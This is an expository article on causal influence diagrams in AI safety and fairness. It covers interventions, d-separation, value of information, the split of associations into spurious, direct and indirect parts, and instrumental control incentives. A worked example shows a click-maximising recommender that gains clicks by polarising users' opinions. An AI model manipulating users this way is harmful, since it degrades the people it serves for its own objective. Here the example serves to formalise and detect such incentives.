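# Spurious, direct and indirect incentives in causal influence diagrams

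## Causal influence diagrams, optimal policies and incentives

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent a decision, the agent's utility and other relevant variables. Its arrows represent causal influence, except that an arrow into the decision shows what the agent observes before choosing. Researchers in AI safety and fairness use these diagrams to work out, from the structure of a problem, what an optimal agent has an incentive to learn, respond to or influence. This is difficult because a decision and an outcome can be correlated for several reasons, only some of which involve the decision causing anything.

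People who carry umbrellas get rained on more often than people who do not, but umbrellas do not cause rain. People take umbrellas when they see clouds, and clouds bring rain. Nobody wants this association for its own sake, and a person who hoped for a dry day would gain nothing by leaving the umbrella at home. Yet anyone who sensibly takes an umbrella on cloudy days and leaves it behind on clear ones produces the association, and would be worse off if they stopped. Whether they have an incentive to produce it depends on what counts as an incentive, and making that exact requires some formal definitions.

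### Causal models and interventions

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) adopt the structural causal model of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It consists of a set of endogenous variables (the ones the modeller wants to describe), one exogenous variable for each of them (representing all other factors that could affect it), a function for each endogenous variable, and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. The function for a variable V computes its value from V's parents, which are other endogenous variables, and V's own exogenous variable. No variable may affect itself, either directly or through other variables. All randomness comes from the exogenous variables, so their values determine the values of all the endogenous variables.

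The model's graph has an arrow from each parent to its child. The descendants of V are the nodes that can be reached from V by following arrows forward, and its ancestors are the nodes from which V can be reached. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out that an arrow marks a mechanism that may exist, not one that must. A missing arrow is a stronger claim, because it rules out such a mechanism.

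An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged, which removes the arrows into X. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates how this differs from observation with the graph S → H, where S is whether a sprinkler works and H is whether the grass is healthy. The probability is 0.45 that both hold, 0.45 that neither holds, and 0.05 for each of the mixed cases. Someone who sees healthy grass can infer that the sprinkler probably works, since P(S = 1 | H = 1) = 0.9, but laying healthy turf reveals nothing about the sprinkler, so P(S = 1 | do(H = 1)) stays at 0.5. Because S causes H, observing that the sprinkler works and making it work give the same probability of healthy grass, P(H = 1 | S = 1) = P(H = 1 | do(S = 1)) = 0.9.

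The functions are needed for questions about what would have happened otherwise. Y_x denotes the value that Y takes under do(X = x), with the exogenous variables unchanged. Carey notes that two models can give the same answers about every intervention and still give different answers about these counterfactuals. For example, 90% of lawns in one population might thrive only with the sprinkler on and 10% only with it off. In a second population, 80% might thrive only with it on, 10% thrive regardless and 10% die regardless. In both populations, 90% of lawns are healthy with the sprinkler on and 10% with it off. But a lawn that is healthy with the sprinkler off would be unhealthy with it on in the first population and healthy in the second.

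A common cause of two variables is a third that influences each of them by a route that does not pass through the other. In umbrella ← clouds → rain, the clouds are a common cause. That same graph shows a back-door path, which is any path between X and Y whose first arrow points into X. A path whose arrows all run forward from X to Y carries X's causal influence on Y; a back-door path carries none of it, though it may carry a good deal of association. In the definition above the exogenous variables are independent of one another, which means that a common cause has to appear in the graph as a node, whether or not anyone observes it. (*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* uses a looser convention, common in the causal literature, where a double-headed arrow marks an unobserved common cause.)

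Which paths carry association depends on what one already knows, and there are only three patterns to check.

- **Chain:** clouds → rain → wet ground. Clouds predict wet ground. Once one knows whether it rained, they add nothing.
- **Fork:** umbrella ← clouds → rain. Umbrellas predict rain until one knows about the clouds.
- **Collider:** burglar → alarm ← earthquake, an old example of Pearl's. Burglars and earthquakes have nothing to do with each other until the alarm rings. After that, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. A call from the security company has the same effect, because the call is evidence of the alarm.

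Given a set Z of known variables, a path is open if every middle node of a chain or fork on it is outside Z, and every collider on it is in Z or has a descendant in Z. If no path between X and Y is open, then Z d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every model with that graph. If some path is open, they are dependent given Z in at least one model with that graph, and Carey cites a 1995 result by Meek that they are dependent in almost all such models.

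### Adding an agent

A causal influence diagram (CID) sorts the nodes of such a graph into decisions, utilities and ordinary variables. Authors usually draw decisions as rectangles and utilities as diamonds. Utility nodes take real numbers as values and, in the 2021 definition, have no children. Most published results concern diagrams with a single decision D. For the umbrella the diagram has four arrows:

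clouds → umbrella, clouds → rain, rain → comfort, umbrella → comfort

The umbrella is the decision and comfort is the utility. The arrow from clouds to umbrella is an information link because the person looks at the sky before leaving the house. The decision context consists of the values of everything the agent observes when deciding.

Every node except the decision has a given function. The agent supplies the decision's function by choosing a policy, which maps the decision context, and possibly some private randomness, to a decision. A policy is optimal if it maximizes the expected sum of the utilities, and there may be several optimal policies.

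Plugging a policy into the diagram gives an ordinary structural causal model, so everything said so far about interventions and d-separation applies. Interventions are made after the policy is fixed, so the policy cannot adapt to them. For example, under do(umbrella = 1) the person carries an umbrella whatever the sky looks like.

By these definitions, variables that are not descendants of the decision have the same distribution under every policy, so the agent's policy cannot change the chance of rain. The policy can change the *joint* distribution of umbrella and rain, because the agent can make carrying an umbrella correlate with rain by carrying one when it is cloudy, or make the two independent by deciding with a coin toss.

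The other fact is that holding the decision context fixed blocks every back-door path out of the decision. Every arrow into the decision comes from something the agent observes, so each of these paths passes first through an observation, which is never a collider on the path. Any association between decision and outcome among cases with the same context is therefore causal, and a spurious association can arise only across cases with different contexts.

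Influence diagrams predate their causal interpretation. Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced them as a tool for decision analysts, in the mid-1970s according to their *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005). Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, dates them to the late 1970s and adds that the founding manuscript remained a 1981 technical report until the journal *Decision Analysis* published it in 2005. Pearl meanwhile developed Bayesian networks, graphs that encode which variables are independent of which, and then structural causal models. In *Influence Diagrams: Historical and Personal Perspectives* (2005), he attributes the original diagrams' slight effect on automated reasoning to their lack of a formal basis for independence and inference. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid described a hybrid, an influence diagram with structural functions. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues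 (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, then required every arrow to be causal and used the diagrams to predict what an optimising system would do rather than to advise a person. The 2021 paper by Everitt, Carey and others combined that work with a second preprint and added structural functions, and Carey's 2024 thesis extended it again. Researchers now use the diagrams as a common language for other problems. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the task of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

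Every arrow in a causal influence diagram must be causal. In an ordinary influence diagram, only the decision's effects on its descendants need a causal interpretation, and arrows upstream of the decision can point either way as long as the probabilities are right. Suppose a person decides whether to take an umbrella by reading a barometer. The graphs pressure → barometer → umbrella and pressure ← barometer → umbrella can fit exactly the same probabilities under every policy, but only the first implies that the person's decision would change if the air pressure changed. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues use an abstract example with this structure to show that ordinary influence diagrams get some incentives wrong.

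### Present under every optimal policy

Something is incentivised if it is present under every optimal policy. The 2021 paper includes this condition in the definition of each new incentive concept. It also suggests applying the condition to any notion of unfairness, by checking whether all optimal policies are unfair in that sense.

The definition says "every" optimal policy because policies can tie for optimal. Suppose someone owns two equally good umbrellas, one black and one blue, and always takes one of them. It is optimal to take the black one on cloudy days and the blue one on clear days, so that a black umbrella predicts rain. It is just as good to take the black one every day, and then colour predicts nothing. If presence under *some* optimal policy were enough, this person would have an incentive to match the colour of the umbrella to the sky, and an equal incentive to do the reverse.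 One of Carey's proofs relies on the extreme case, in which the decision cannot affect utility at all and so every policy is optimal. If the definition said "some", such an agent would have an incentive to do everything it could do, whereas under "every" it has no incentive to do anything that it could have left undone.

The drawback is that the test shows whether an incentive exists, but not how strong it is. Suppose the black umbrella is very slightly better in the rain and the blue one very slightly better in the sun. If clouds are a good enough guide to the weather, the test counts matching the umbrella to the sky as incentivised, even though no real person would notice the gain. A system that is only roughly optimal, as every trained system is, might ignore that gain. In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues concede a related limit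 of graphical analysis, which can only distinguish some incentive to respond from none.

A variable can pass the test even if the agent gains nothing from influencing it. A person who takes an umbrella on cloudy days leaves the umbrella stand emptier on wet days. If the umbrella is worth carrying, this happens under every optimal policy, although the state of the stand is of no use to anybody. The literature distinguishes instrumental control incentives, which cover only influence on which the agent's utility depends, from impact incentives, which also cover side effects.

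### What a graph can rule out

Checking every optimal policy requires the functions and the probabilities, but the analyst often has only the graph. A graphical criterion is a rule that uses only the graph. It is *sound* if it rules out an incentive only when no model with that graph has the incentive. It is *complete* if it rules out the incentive whenever no model with that graph has it.

If a sound criterion finds no incentive in a graph, no model with that graph has one, whatever the numbers turn out to be. A positive result from a complete criterion means only that at least one model with the graph has the incentive, and the model at hand may not. In the umbrella diagram, for example, suppose that rain spoils the day by the same amount with or without an umbrella, and that carrying one is a small nuisance. The graph is unchanged and comfort still depends on rain, but leaving the umbrella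 at home is now always best, so the clouds make no difference to the decision. The papers rightly say that a graph *admits* an incentive, since the graph alone doesn't show whether a particular model has it.

### Requisite observations and value of information

Not everything that an agent observes helps it to choose. An observation X is nonrequisite if the decision and the other observations together d-separate X from every utility node downstream of the decision. In symbols, with Pa for the set of observations and U for those utility nodes:

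X ⊥ U | (Pa ∪ {D}) \ {X}

Otherwise X is requisite. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues explain the condition with a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on physical activity, which the system cannot observe. It does observe a step count from a fitness tracker, and also a noisy estimate of walking distance that someone has computed from the step count and nothing else. The path

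step count ← activity → fitness

is open, because activity is unobserved, and so the step count is requisite. From the distance estimate, the way to fitness through activity runs back through the step count, which the system already knows, and the only other way runs through the decision itself. The estimate is nonrequisite. It does carry information about activity, just none that the step count has not already supplied. Take away the step count and the estimate would become requisite.

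The same example shows that a requisite observation can be worthless in a particular model. Suppose the distance estimate is an exact conversion of the step count, at a fixed number of metres per step. Then the system could do just as well with the distance estimate alone. The step count is still requisite, because d-separation does not account for exact conversions.

The value of information of a variable X is the best expected utility the agent could achieve if it observed X, minus the best it could achieve without observing X. Carey's example is a game that gives a utility of 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed and 0 otherwise. The best expected utility is 1 if the player sees the coin and 0.5 if not, so seeing the coin has a value of 0.5. The definition also covers variables that the agent does not observe, since one can add the missing information link and compare. In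 the fitness example, physical activity has positive value even though no tracker measures it. The definition excludes descendants of the decision, because observing one before deciding would create a cycle in the graph.

A single-decision diagram admits positive value of information for X exactly when X is requisite once the link from X to the decision is in place. Fagiuoli and Zaffalon (1998) and Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001) proved the soundness half of this theorem. Completeness took longer to prove because an open path shows only that utility may depend on X. X could shift the utility of every option equally, as when rain spoils the day whatever the agent does, and then knowing X would not help the agent choose. Proving completeness therefore requires constructing, for each graph with an open path, a model in which knowing X raises expected utility. Nielsen and Jensen omitted that step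 in their 1999 attempt, and the 2021 paper claims the first correct proof. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk et al., 2022) extended the result to problems with several decisions, provided that anything the agent forgets between decisions would have been no use to it later. As of 2024, Carey still had no complete criterion for problems without that property.

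The most useful result in this group for questions about incentives is the 2021 paper's lemma that every single-decision problem has an optimal policy that depends only on requisite observations. The proof takes any optimal policy and replaces its nonrequisite inputs with fixed values, whatever the agent actually observes. The resulting policy ignores the nonrequisite observations but is still optimal, because they are jointly d-separated from utility given the decision and the requisite observations. A choice that is best under one set of nonrequisite values is therefore equally good under any other.

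The lemma guarantees that at least one optimal policy ignores nonrequisite observations, but other optimal policies may depend on them. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and noticing whether the newspaper has come. Only the forecast is requisite. When watering and not watering are equally good, Mr Jones can base his choice on whether the newspaper has come and still act optimally. But another optimal policy ignores the newspaper, so he never has an incentive to make his decision depend on it. By the same reasoning, there is never an incentive for behaviour that requires the decision to depend on a nonrequisite observation.

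## How an association divides into spurious, direct and indirect parts

Once an agent has a policy, its decision is a random variable, and we can ask how much of its association with an outcome runs along each path in the graph. Sewall Wright answered this for linear models in the 1920s with path analysis. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, answered it for models of any form. Their paper is about discrimination, so the cause is a protected attribute such as religion, and the outcome is somebody else's decision, such as whether to hire. They do not apply the result to an agent's influence on the world, but the mathematics allows it.

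Suppose that a fair coin C lands heads (1) or tails (0). An agent sees the coin and then chooses D, which is 1 with probability 0.8 after heads and 0.2 after tails. A third variable M copies the decision, so that M = D, and the outcome is

X = 2C + D + 3M

Three paths connect the decision D with the outcome X. The arrow D → X is direct. The path D → M → X is indirect, and M is the mediator, a variable that lies on a causal path between D and X. The path D ← C → X is a back-door path. The example has no utility node because the division doesn't depend on whether the policy is good.

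### Seeing a value and setting it

The total variation is the difference in the average outcome between cases where one sees D = 1 and cases where one sees D = 0:

TV = E[X | D = 1] − E[X | D = 0]

When D = 1, the coin is heads 80% of the time, so X averages 1.6 + 1 + 3 = 5.6. When D = 0, the coin is heads 20% of the time and X averages 0.4. The total variation is the difference, 5.2.

The total effect replaces seeing with setting:

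TE = E[X | do(D = 1)] − E[X | do(D = 0)]

Setting D leaves the coin fair, so the averages become 5 and 1, and the total effect is their difference, 4. The remaining 1.2 of the association is spurious.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, give each value of D an experimental spurious effect of its own, which is the gap between seeing that value and setting it:

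Exp-SE(d) = E[X | D = d] − E[X | do(D = d)]

For D = 1 this is 5.6 − 5 = 0.6, and for D = 0 it is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Adding and subtracting the two interventional averages in the definition of total variation gives

TV = TE + Exp-SE(1) − Exp-SE(0)

which here is 4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 5.2. The spurious part of the total variation is therefore a difference between two spurious effects. Statisticians already used a version of the quantity as a test: if seeing and setting give the same answer, there is no sign of confounding. Plecko and Bareinboim's contribution is to treat its size as interesting too.

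### Direct and indirect effects

Holding the mediator fixed isolates the direct path. Let X(d, m) be the value of X when an experimenter sets D to d and M to m. The *controlled direct effect* is E[X(1, m)] − E[X(0, m)], which is 1 in the example for either value of m. It has no indirect counterpart, because a fixed mediator cannot transmit any effect of D.

Pearl's *natural* effects, from 2001, get round this by letting the mediator take the value it would have had under one decision while the agent makes the other. Let M_0 be the value of M under do(D = 0) and M_1 its value under do(D = 1). As before, X_0 and X_1 are the values of X under those interventions. The natural direct and indirect effects of moving from 0 to 1 are

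NDE(0→1) = E[X(1, M_0)] − E[X_0]

NIE(0→1) = E[X(0, M_1)] − E[X_0]

To find the direct effect, we change the decision but keep the mediator at the value it would have had without the change. To find the indirect effect, we keep the decision at 0 but give the mediator the value it would have had if the decision had changed. In the example, the direct effect is 2 − 1 = 1 and the indirect effect is 4 − 1 = 3, which sum to the total effect of 4.

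That sum is a feature of additive models. Add a term that pays out only when D and M are both 1:

X = 2C + D + 3M + DM

Setting D to 1 now yields 6 on average, and setting it to 0 still yields 1, so the total effect is 5. But the natural direct effect is still 1 and the natural indirect effect is still 3. These add up to only 4 because the remaining unit appears only when the direct and indirect changes happen together, and each natural effect includes just one of those changes.

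Reversing one of the two transitions restores the sum. Going from 1 to 0, the natural indirect effect is

NIE(1→0) = E[X(1, M_0)] − E[X_1] = 2 − 6 = −4

and subtracting it from the direct effect gives 1 − (−4) = 5. This works because E[X(1, M_0)] appears in both effects and cancels. One can equally well reverse the direct effect: NDE(1→0) = E[X(0, M_1)] − E[X_1] = 4 − 6 = −2, and 3 − (−2) = 5. The extra unit counts as indirect in one sum and as direct in the other. It belongs to the combination, and a rule with only two headings has to put it somewhere.

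### The causal explanation formula

Natural effects are averages over the whole population, whereas total variation compares two groups that may differ from the start. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore define effects within the group that actually had a given value of D. Written for averages, their counterfactual direct, indirect and spurious effects are

DE(0→1 | d) = E[X(1, M_0) | D = d] − E[X_0 | D = d]

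IE(0→1 | d) = E[X(0, M_1) | D = d] − E[X_0 | D = d]

SE(0→1) = E[X_0 | D = 1] − E[X | D = 0]

Here E[X_0 | D = 1] is the average outcome that the cases with D = 1 would have had with the decision set to 0. The coin was heads in 80% of those cases, so this average is 1.6. The cases that actually had D = 0 average 0.4. Both averages are for D = 0, so the difference of 1.2 can only come from the coin.

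The causal explanation formula is

TV = SE(0→1) + IE(0→1 | D = 1) − DE(1→0 | D = 1)

To derive it, start from E[X | D = 1] − E[X | D = 0] and insert two intermediate terms, E[X(0, M_1) | D = 1] and E[X_0 | D = 1], adding and subtracting each:

TV = (E[X | D = 1] − E[X(0, M_1) | D = 1])
 + (E[X(0, M_1) | D = 1] − E[X_0 | D = 1])
 + (E[X_0 | D = 1] − E[X | D = 0])

Since X equals X_1 whenever D = 1, the first line is minus the direct effect of going from 1 to 0. The second line is the indirect effect, and the third is the spurious effect. Zhang and Bareinboim stress that the derivation assumes nothing about the functions or the distribution of the exogenous variables. In the model with the DM term, the average outcome falls from 6.6 to 4.6 when the direct path switches to 0, to 1.6 when the mediator also responds to the switch, and to 0.4 in the other group. The direct part is 2, the indirect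 part 3 and the spurious part 1.2, for a total variation of 6.2.

The minus sign in the formula is easy to misread. It is there because the direct effect runs backwards, from 1 to 0. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) both gloss that term as the advantage a group would have gained without direct discrimination. A mirror-image formula has the minus signs elsewhere:

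TV = DE(0→1 | D = 0) − IE(1→0 | D = 0) − SE(1→0)

Its intermediate terms are averages over the cases with D = 0, and the same 6.2 now divides into 1 direct, 4 indirect and 1.2 spurious. The sign conventions also differ between papers. Exp-SE subtracts the result of setting D to a value from the result of observing D at that value. Zhang and Bareinboim's spurious effect compares two groups, and it changes sign in this example if the baseline is swapped. Their report gives the total variation in its hiring example as 1 in one passage and −1 in another; the definition yields −1.

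In linear models none of this matters, and the three parts add up. Each part is the product of the coefficients along its path, much as Wright described. In the original coin example, the parts are 1 for the direct arrow, 1 × 3 through the mediator, and 0.6 × 2 through the coin, where 0.6 is how much higher the probability of heads is when D = 1.

So far it has made no difference to the causal parts which group one looks at, because the coin adds the same amount to X whatever the agent decides. Suppose instead that the decision achieves more after heads:

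X = 2C + D + 3M + CD

The cases with D = 1 contain more heads, so the decision matters more in them. The total variation is 6, and how it divides depends on the population used to average the causal effects.

| Causal effects averaged over | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with D = 1 | 1.8 | 3 | 1.2 |
| All cases | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Cases with D = 0 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.8 |

The middle row uses Plecko and Bareinboim's experimental spurious effects. When the decision has two values, the spurious part in this row is always a weighted average of the spurious parts in the other two. None of the rows is more correct than the others. The top row suits someone who wants to know what choosing 1 achieved in the cases where the agent chose it, and the middle row suits someone planning to impose D = 1 on everyone. The statement "30% of the association is spurious" is incomplete on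 its own, because 20%, 25% and 30% are all defensible for this model.

### Dividing the spurious part among common causes

Real problems rarely have a single common cause. Plecko and Bareinboim's method for sharing out the spurious effect starts from the fact that seeing D = 1 is evidence about whatever led to D = 1, while setting D = 1 is evidence of nothing. In between lies a mixed calculation, where the observation updates the probabilities of some exogenous variables and leaves the rest alone. They call it partial abduction. If U is the set of variables left alone, the average outcome is

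Σ_u P(u) E[X | D = d, U = u]

This is the ordinary average given D = d when U is empty, and the average under do(D = d) when U contains every common cause. Adding the common causes to U one at a time changes the first average into the second, and the change at each step is the share of Exp-SE(d) attributed to the variable just added. The shares add up to Exp-SE(d) because the intermediate terms cancel.

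The worked example is *semi-Markovian*, meaning that a hidden variable may influence more than one variable in the graph. It has a cause D, an outcome X and five fair coins. Two of the coins, A and B, are hidden common causes, and the other three each affect only one variable.

- D = 1 if its own coin lands heads and at least one of A and B does too.
- Z1 = 1 if A and Z1's own coin both land heads.
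- Z2 = 1 if B or Z2's own coin lands heads, or both.
- X = D + Z1 + Z2.

If we observe D = 1, Z1 has probability 1/3 and Z2 has probability 5/6, so X averages 13/6. Under do(D = 1), these probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4, so X averages 2. The spurious effect is the difference between the two averages, 1/6.

We find A's share by leaving A at even odds and updating everything else. If A is heads, D = 1 gives no information about B, and Z1 and Z2 have probabilities 1/2 and 3/4. If A is tails, B must be heads, and those probabilities are 0 and 1. Averaging the two cases gives 17/8 for X. A's share is 13/6 − 17/8 = 1/24, and B's share is the remaining 1/8, three times as large.

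This result reflects the order of the steps rather than a fact about B. If we leave B at even odds first, the average is again 17/8, so B gets 1/24 and A gets 1/8. The two coins are rival explanations of D = 1, like the burglar and the earthquake, so how much observing D = 1 changes the probabilities for one coin depends on what we assume about the other. Plecko and Bareinboim define the shares relative to an order, so this isn't an error, but it means a share alone can't establish which common cause matters more.

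When one common cause influences another, the graph suggests taking the cause before its effect. Plecko and Bareinboim also give an example of this, in which Z1 makes Z2 more likely and both make D = 1 more likely. They report shares of 0.06 for Z1 and 0.18 for Z2, but their calculation uses the wrong conditional probability for the case Z1 = 0. The correct shares are about 0.14 and 0.10, so Z1 has the larger share.

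They also apply the method to court records from Broward County, Florida, where a commercial algorithm predicted whether people would reoffend within two years. For white defendants, the experimental spurious effect on a high-risk prediction was −0.026, with a margin of 0.004. Taking sex first and age second, the only order they report, they attribute −0.004 to sex and −0.022, or about 85% of the total, to age.

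### Baselines, mediators and cancellation

Zhang and Bareinboim read the size of a part as the amount of association that would disappear if somebody blocked the path. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 when a weighted sum of the other variables passes a threshold, and a total variation of 0.352 divides into 0.231 spurious, 0.075 direct and 0.046 indirect. (One line of the paper swaps the spurious and indirect figures.) They predict that a policy that removes the spurious path would leave a total variation of 0.121.

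Deleting a term like this is safe in a linear model, but with interaction the answer depends on how one blocks the path. In the coin example with the DM term, total variation is 6.2. Fixing M at 0 makes the outcome 2C + D and reduces total variation to 2.2, a drop of 4. Fixing M at 1 reduces it to 3.2, a drop of 3. The two versions of the causal explanation formula gave these same two values for the indirect part, and each correctly predicts the drop for one way of disabling the mediator.

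The line between direct and indirect also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model omits M, the outcome in the original example is 2C + 4D and the whole causal effect of 4 is direct. If someone later finds a variable that carries the influence of the arrow D → X, the direct part drops to zero and all 4 units are indirect, though the world is the same in both cases. An effect is direct only relative to a list of mediators, so a claim about a direct effect means little without that list. The line between causal and spurious depends less on this choice, since adding a mediator to a causal path doesn't make the path spurious.

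A total variation of zero is poor evidence that the parts are zero. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Linear Structural Equation Models* (2012) describes how a causal effect and a spurious correlation with opposite signs can leave almost no correlation, which is called parametric cancellation. In the coin example, changing one coefficient is enough to cause this. If heads lowered X by 20/3 instead of raising it by 2, the spurious part would be −4. This would cancel the decision's effect of +4 on the outcome, and the decision would look irrelevant.

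Direct and indirect effects can also hide each other. Zhang and Bareinboim simulate a model where changing the cause flips the outcome and changing the mediator flips it back. Changing either one alone lowers the probability of the outcome from 0.9 to 0.1, but any real change in the cause also changes the mediator, so the probability stays at 0.9. From 5,000 samples, they estimated a direct effect of −0.81, an indirect effect of −0.80 and a total variation of 0.009. Because the two effects have the same sign, adding them gives about −1.6, although the true total effect is zero. This is an extreme case of the interaction problem in the coin example.

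The same simulation has a hidden common cause, but its spurious effect is zero. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that a part is zero whenever the graph lacks the matching kind of path (a direct arrow, an indirect path or a back-door path). A nonzero part therefore shows that the matching path exists, but a part can be zero even when the path is there.

### What data and experiments can settle

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, point out that statistical measures alone cannot distinguish the mechanisms behind a disparity, even with unlimited data. How much additional information is needed depends on whether one wants to measure the spurious, direct or indirect part.

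Separating causal from spurious is the easier task. Observation gives the total variation, and an experiment that assigns D at random gives the total effect. If the coin is recorded and is the only common cause, averaging over the coin gives the total effect without an experiment. For a decision with two values, the group-specific figures follow by arithmetic. X_0 averages 1 over everyone and 0.4 over the half of cases with D = 0, so it must average 1.6 over the other half. This shortcut fails with more than two values. An experimenter would have to find out what each subject was about to choose and then assign D at random. Zhang and Bareinboim rely on a procedure of this kind when there are hidden common causes.

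Separating the direct part from the indirect part is harder, because X(1, M_0) combines one decision with the value the mediator would have taken under the other, and no experiment can apply both decisions to the same case. Suppose that X is always 0 when D = 0, and that when D = 1, X is 1 if M matches a hidden fair coin and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that when D = 1, M is a fair coin toss independent of the hidden coin. When D = 0, M could be another independent toss or a copy of the hidden coin. Every experiment that sets D, M or both has the same results either way, but the natural direct effect is 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

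The assumption that exogenous variables are independent rules out the copy, which would make the hidden coin a common cause of M and X that is missing from the graph. On that assumption, and with all the common causes on record, Zhang and Bareinboim show that ordinary data suffice. The direct effect, for example, is

DE(0→1 | d) = Σ (E[X | D = 1, m, c] − E[X | D = 0, m, c]) × P(m | D = 0, c) × P(c | D = d)

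where the sum runs over the values m of the mediator and c of the common cause. Analogous formulas give the other two parts. The assumption does real work here, and no experiment on D and M can confirm it.

The data must also be varied enough. The formula requires cases with D = 1 and M = 0, but these never occur in the coin example because M always equals D. The observations therefore fit X = 2C + D + 3M and X = 2C + 4D equally well. Telling the two equations apart requires an experiment that sets M separately from D, although observations alone are enough to work out that 4 of the 5.2 units are causal.

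Plecko and Bareinboim prove that data are enough to calculate the share due to each of several common causes if each exogenous variable affects only one variable in the graph, all the common causes are recorded, and they are taken in an order that puts causes before effects. In another order, the data may not determine the shares. They construct two models that produce identical data but give different values for one of the intermediate averages, 1 in one model and 0.93 in the other. They name the need for a full causal diagram as the main limitation of their approach.

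They also state a condition under which data would determine the shares of hidden common causes, but it can't be relied on as stated. For the graph of the five-coin example, the formulas they derive from it assign 1/12 to each of A and B, while their definition gives 1/24 to A and 1/8 to B. The proof assumes that A carries no further information about X once D and Z1 are known. But D is a collider between A and B, so when D = 1, A still carries information about B, which influences X through Z2.

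## Incentives to influence an outcome, directly and indirectly

The division into spurious, direct and indirect parts can be used to study incentives if the cause is an agent's decision, the outcome is the agent's utility, and the mediator is a variable that the decision can influence. The indirect part is then the utility that the agent gains or loses through that variable.

The standard example is a recommender system that picks posts to maximise a user's clicks. Its designers want it to show what the user likes, but they do not want it to change the user's opinions in order to get more clicks. Posts can influence clicks in two ways:

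posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

Let D = 1 if the system shows polarising posts and D = 0 if it shows ordinary ones. Let O = 1 if the user ends up polarised, and suppose this happens exactly when the posts are polarising, so O = D. The table gives three possible rules for the average number of clicks and, for each rule, the effects of switching from ordinary to polarising posts.

| Changing opinions is | Average clicks | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
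|---|---|---|---|
| a means | 5 − D + 3O | −1 | 3 |
| a side effect | 5 + 2D | 2 | 0 |
| a cost | 5 + 3D − O | 3 | −1 |

Under every rule, polarising posts get 7 clicks and ordinary posts get 5, so the best policy is to show polarising posts, and the user always ends up polarised. In the means case, users dislike polarising posts but click more once they are polarised. In the side-effect case, users like polarising posts, and their opinions don't affect their clicks. In the cost case, users like polarising posts even more but click slightly less once they are polarised.

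### Influence that utility depends on

Carey tells such cases apart with a nested counterfactual, a counterfactual whose intervention is itself the result of another. Let O_d be the opinions that the user would have had under decision d. Then U_{O_d} is the number of clicks when the system makes its usual choice but the user's opinions are O_d. There is an instrumental control incentive on opinions in a given decision context if, for every optimal policy,

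E[U_{O_d} | context] ≠ E[U | context]

where d is some alternative decision. (The printed definition leaves the choice of d implicit.) In the means case, polarising posts would get only 4 clicks if the user's opinions stayed as ordinary posts would have left them. The actual figure is 7, so the incentive is present. In the side-effect case both figures are 7 and the incentive is absent.

Carey identifies the difference between the two sides as a natural indirect effect of the decision on utility. Write U(d, o) for the clicks when the posts are d and the opinions are o, and U_d for the clicks under decision d. In the means case

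NIE(1→0) = E[U(1, O_0)] − E[U_1] = 4 − 7 = −3

The direct part is what remains when the posts change and the opinions do not:

NDE(1→0) = E[U(0, O_1)] − E[U_1] = 8 − 7 = 1

A user already polarised by polarising posts would click one more time if the system switched to ordinary posts. Carey defines no separate incentive for the direct part of the effect, which covers every route from decision to utility that avoids the chosen variable. This part shrinks as the chosen variable moves closer to utility, and if the chosen variable is the clicks themselves, there is no direct part. Carey accordingly lists clicks alongside opinions as a possible object of an instrumental control incentive, and any agent whose decision affects its utility has such an incentive on that utility.

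The definition requires the two sides to differ, in either direction. In the cost case, polarising posts would get 8 clicks if opinions did not change, but they actually get 7. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on opinions even though influencing them loses it a click. Carey's informal description, that the agent can influence the variable and so increase expected utility, fits the means case but is narrower than the definition.

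Everitt and colleagues separate whether a variable is useful to control from whether the agent's decision can control it. An older quantity, the value of control, measures only usefulness. It is how much the agent's best achievable expected utility would rise if the agent could set the variable itself. In Carey's coin-guessing game, a player who cannot see the coin would gain 0.5 in expected utility if they could choose how it lands. The person with the umbrella would also gain from being able to stop the rain. But carrying an umbrella has no effect on rain, so there is no instrumental control incentive.

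A single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable W if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through W to a utility node. Carey proves the "if" and "only if" parts separately.

**Soundness.** Suppose there is no such path. Then W is not a descendant of the decision, or it is not an ancestor of any utility node. If W is not a descendant of the decision, it has the same value whatever the agent decides, so giving it the value it would have had under d changes nothing. If W is not an ancestor of any utility node, changing its value cannot change utility. Either way, U_{W_d} equals U for every setting of the exogenous variables and under every policy, so the two expectations are equal.

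To prove completeness, suppose there is such a path. Let D be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. Utility then equals D, so the only optimal policy chooses D = 1 and gets a utility of 1. If W instead took the value it would have had under D = 0, every later variable on the path would be 0, including utility. This model therefore has the incentive, so the graph admits the incentive.

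The incentive may exist in only some contexts. For example, a recommender has no such incentive with a user who is already polarised and will stay so whatever posts it shows. When an agent makes several decisions, the incentive can also depend on the other decisions. Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9-9. If the agent enters 9 first, its next decision has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit. If it enters 8 first, it can no longer open the lock, so the incentive disappears. To rule out the incentive for one decision regardless of how the agent makes the others, Carey turns the others into ordinary variables and applies the single-decision criterion.

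### Influence that may serve no purpose

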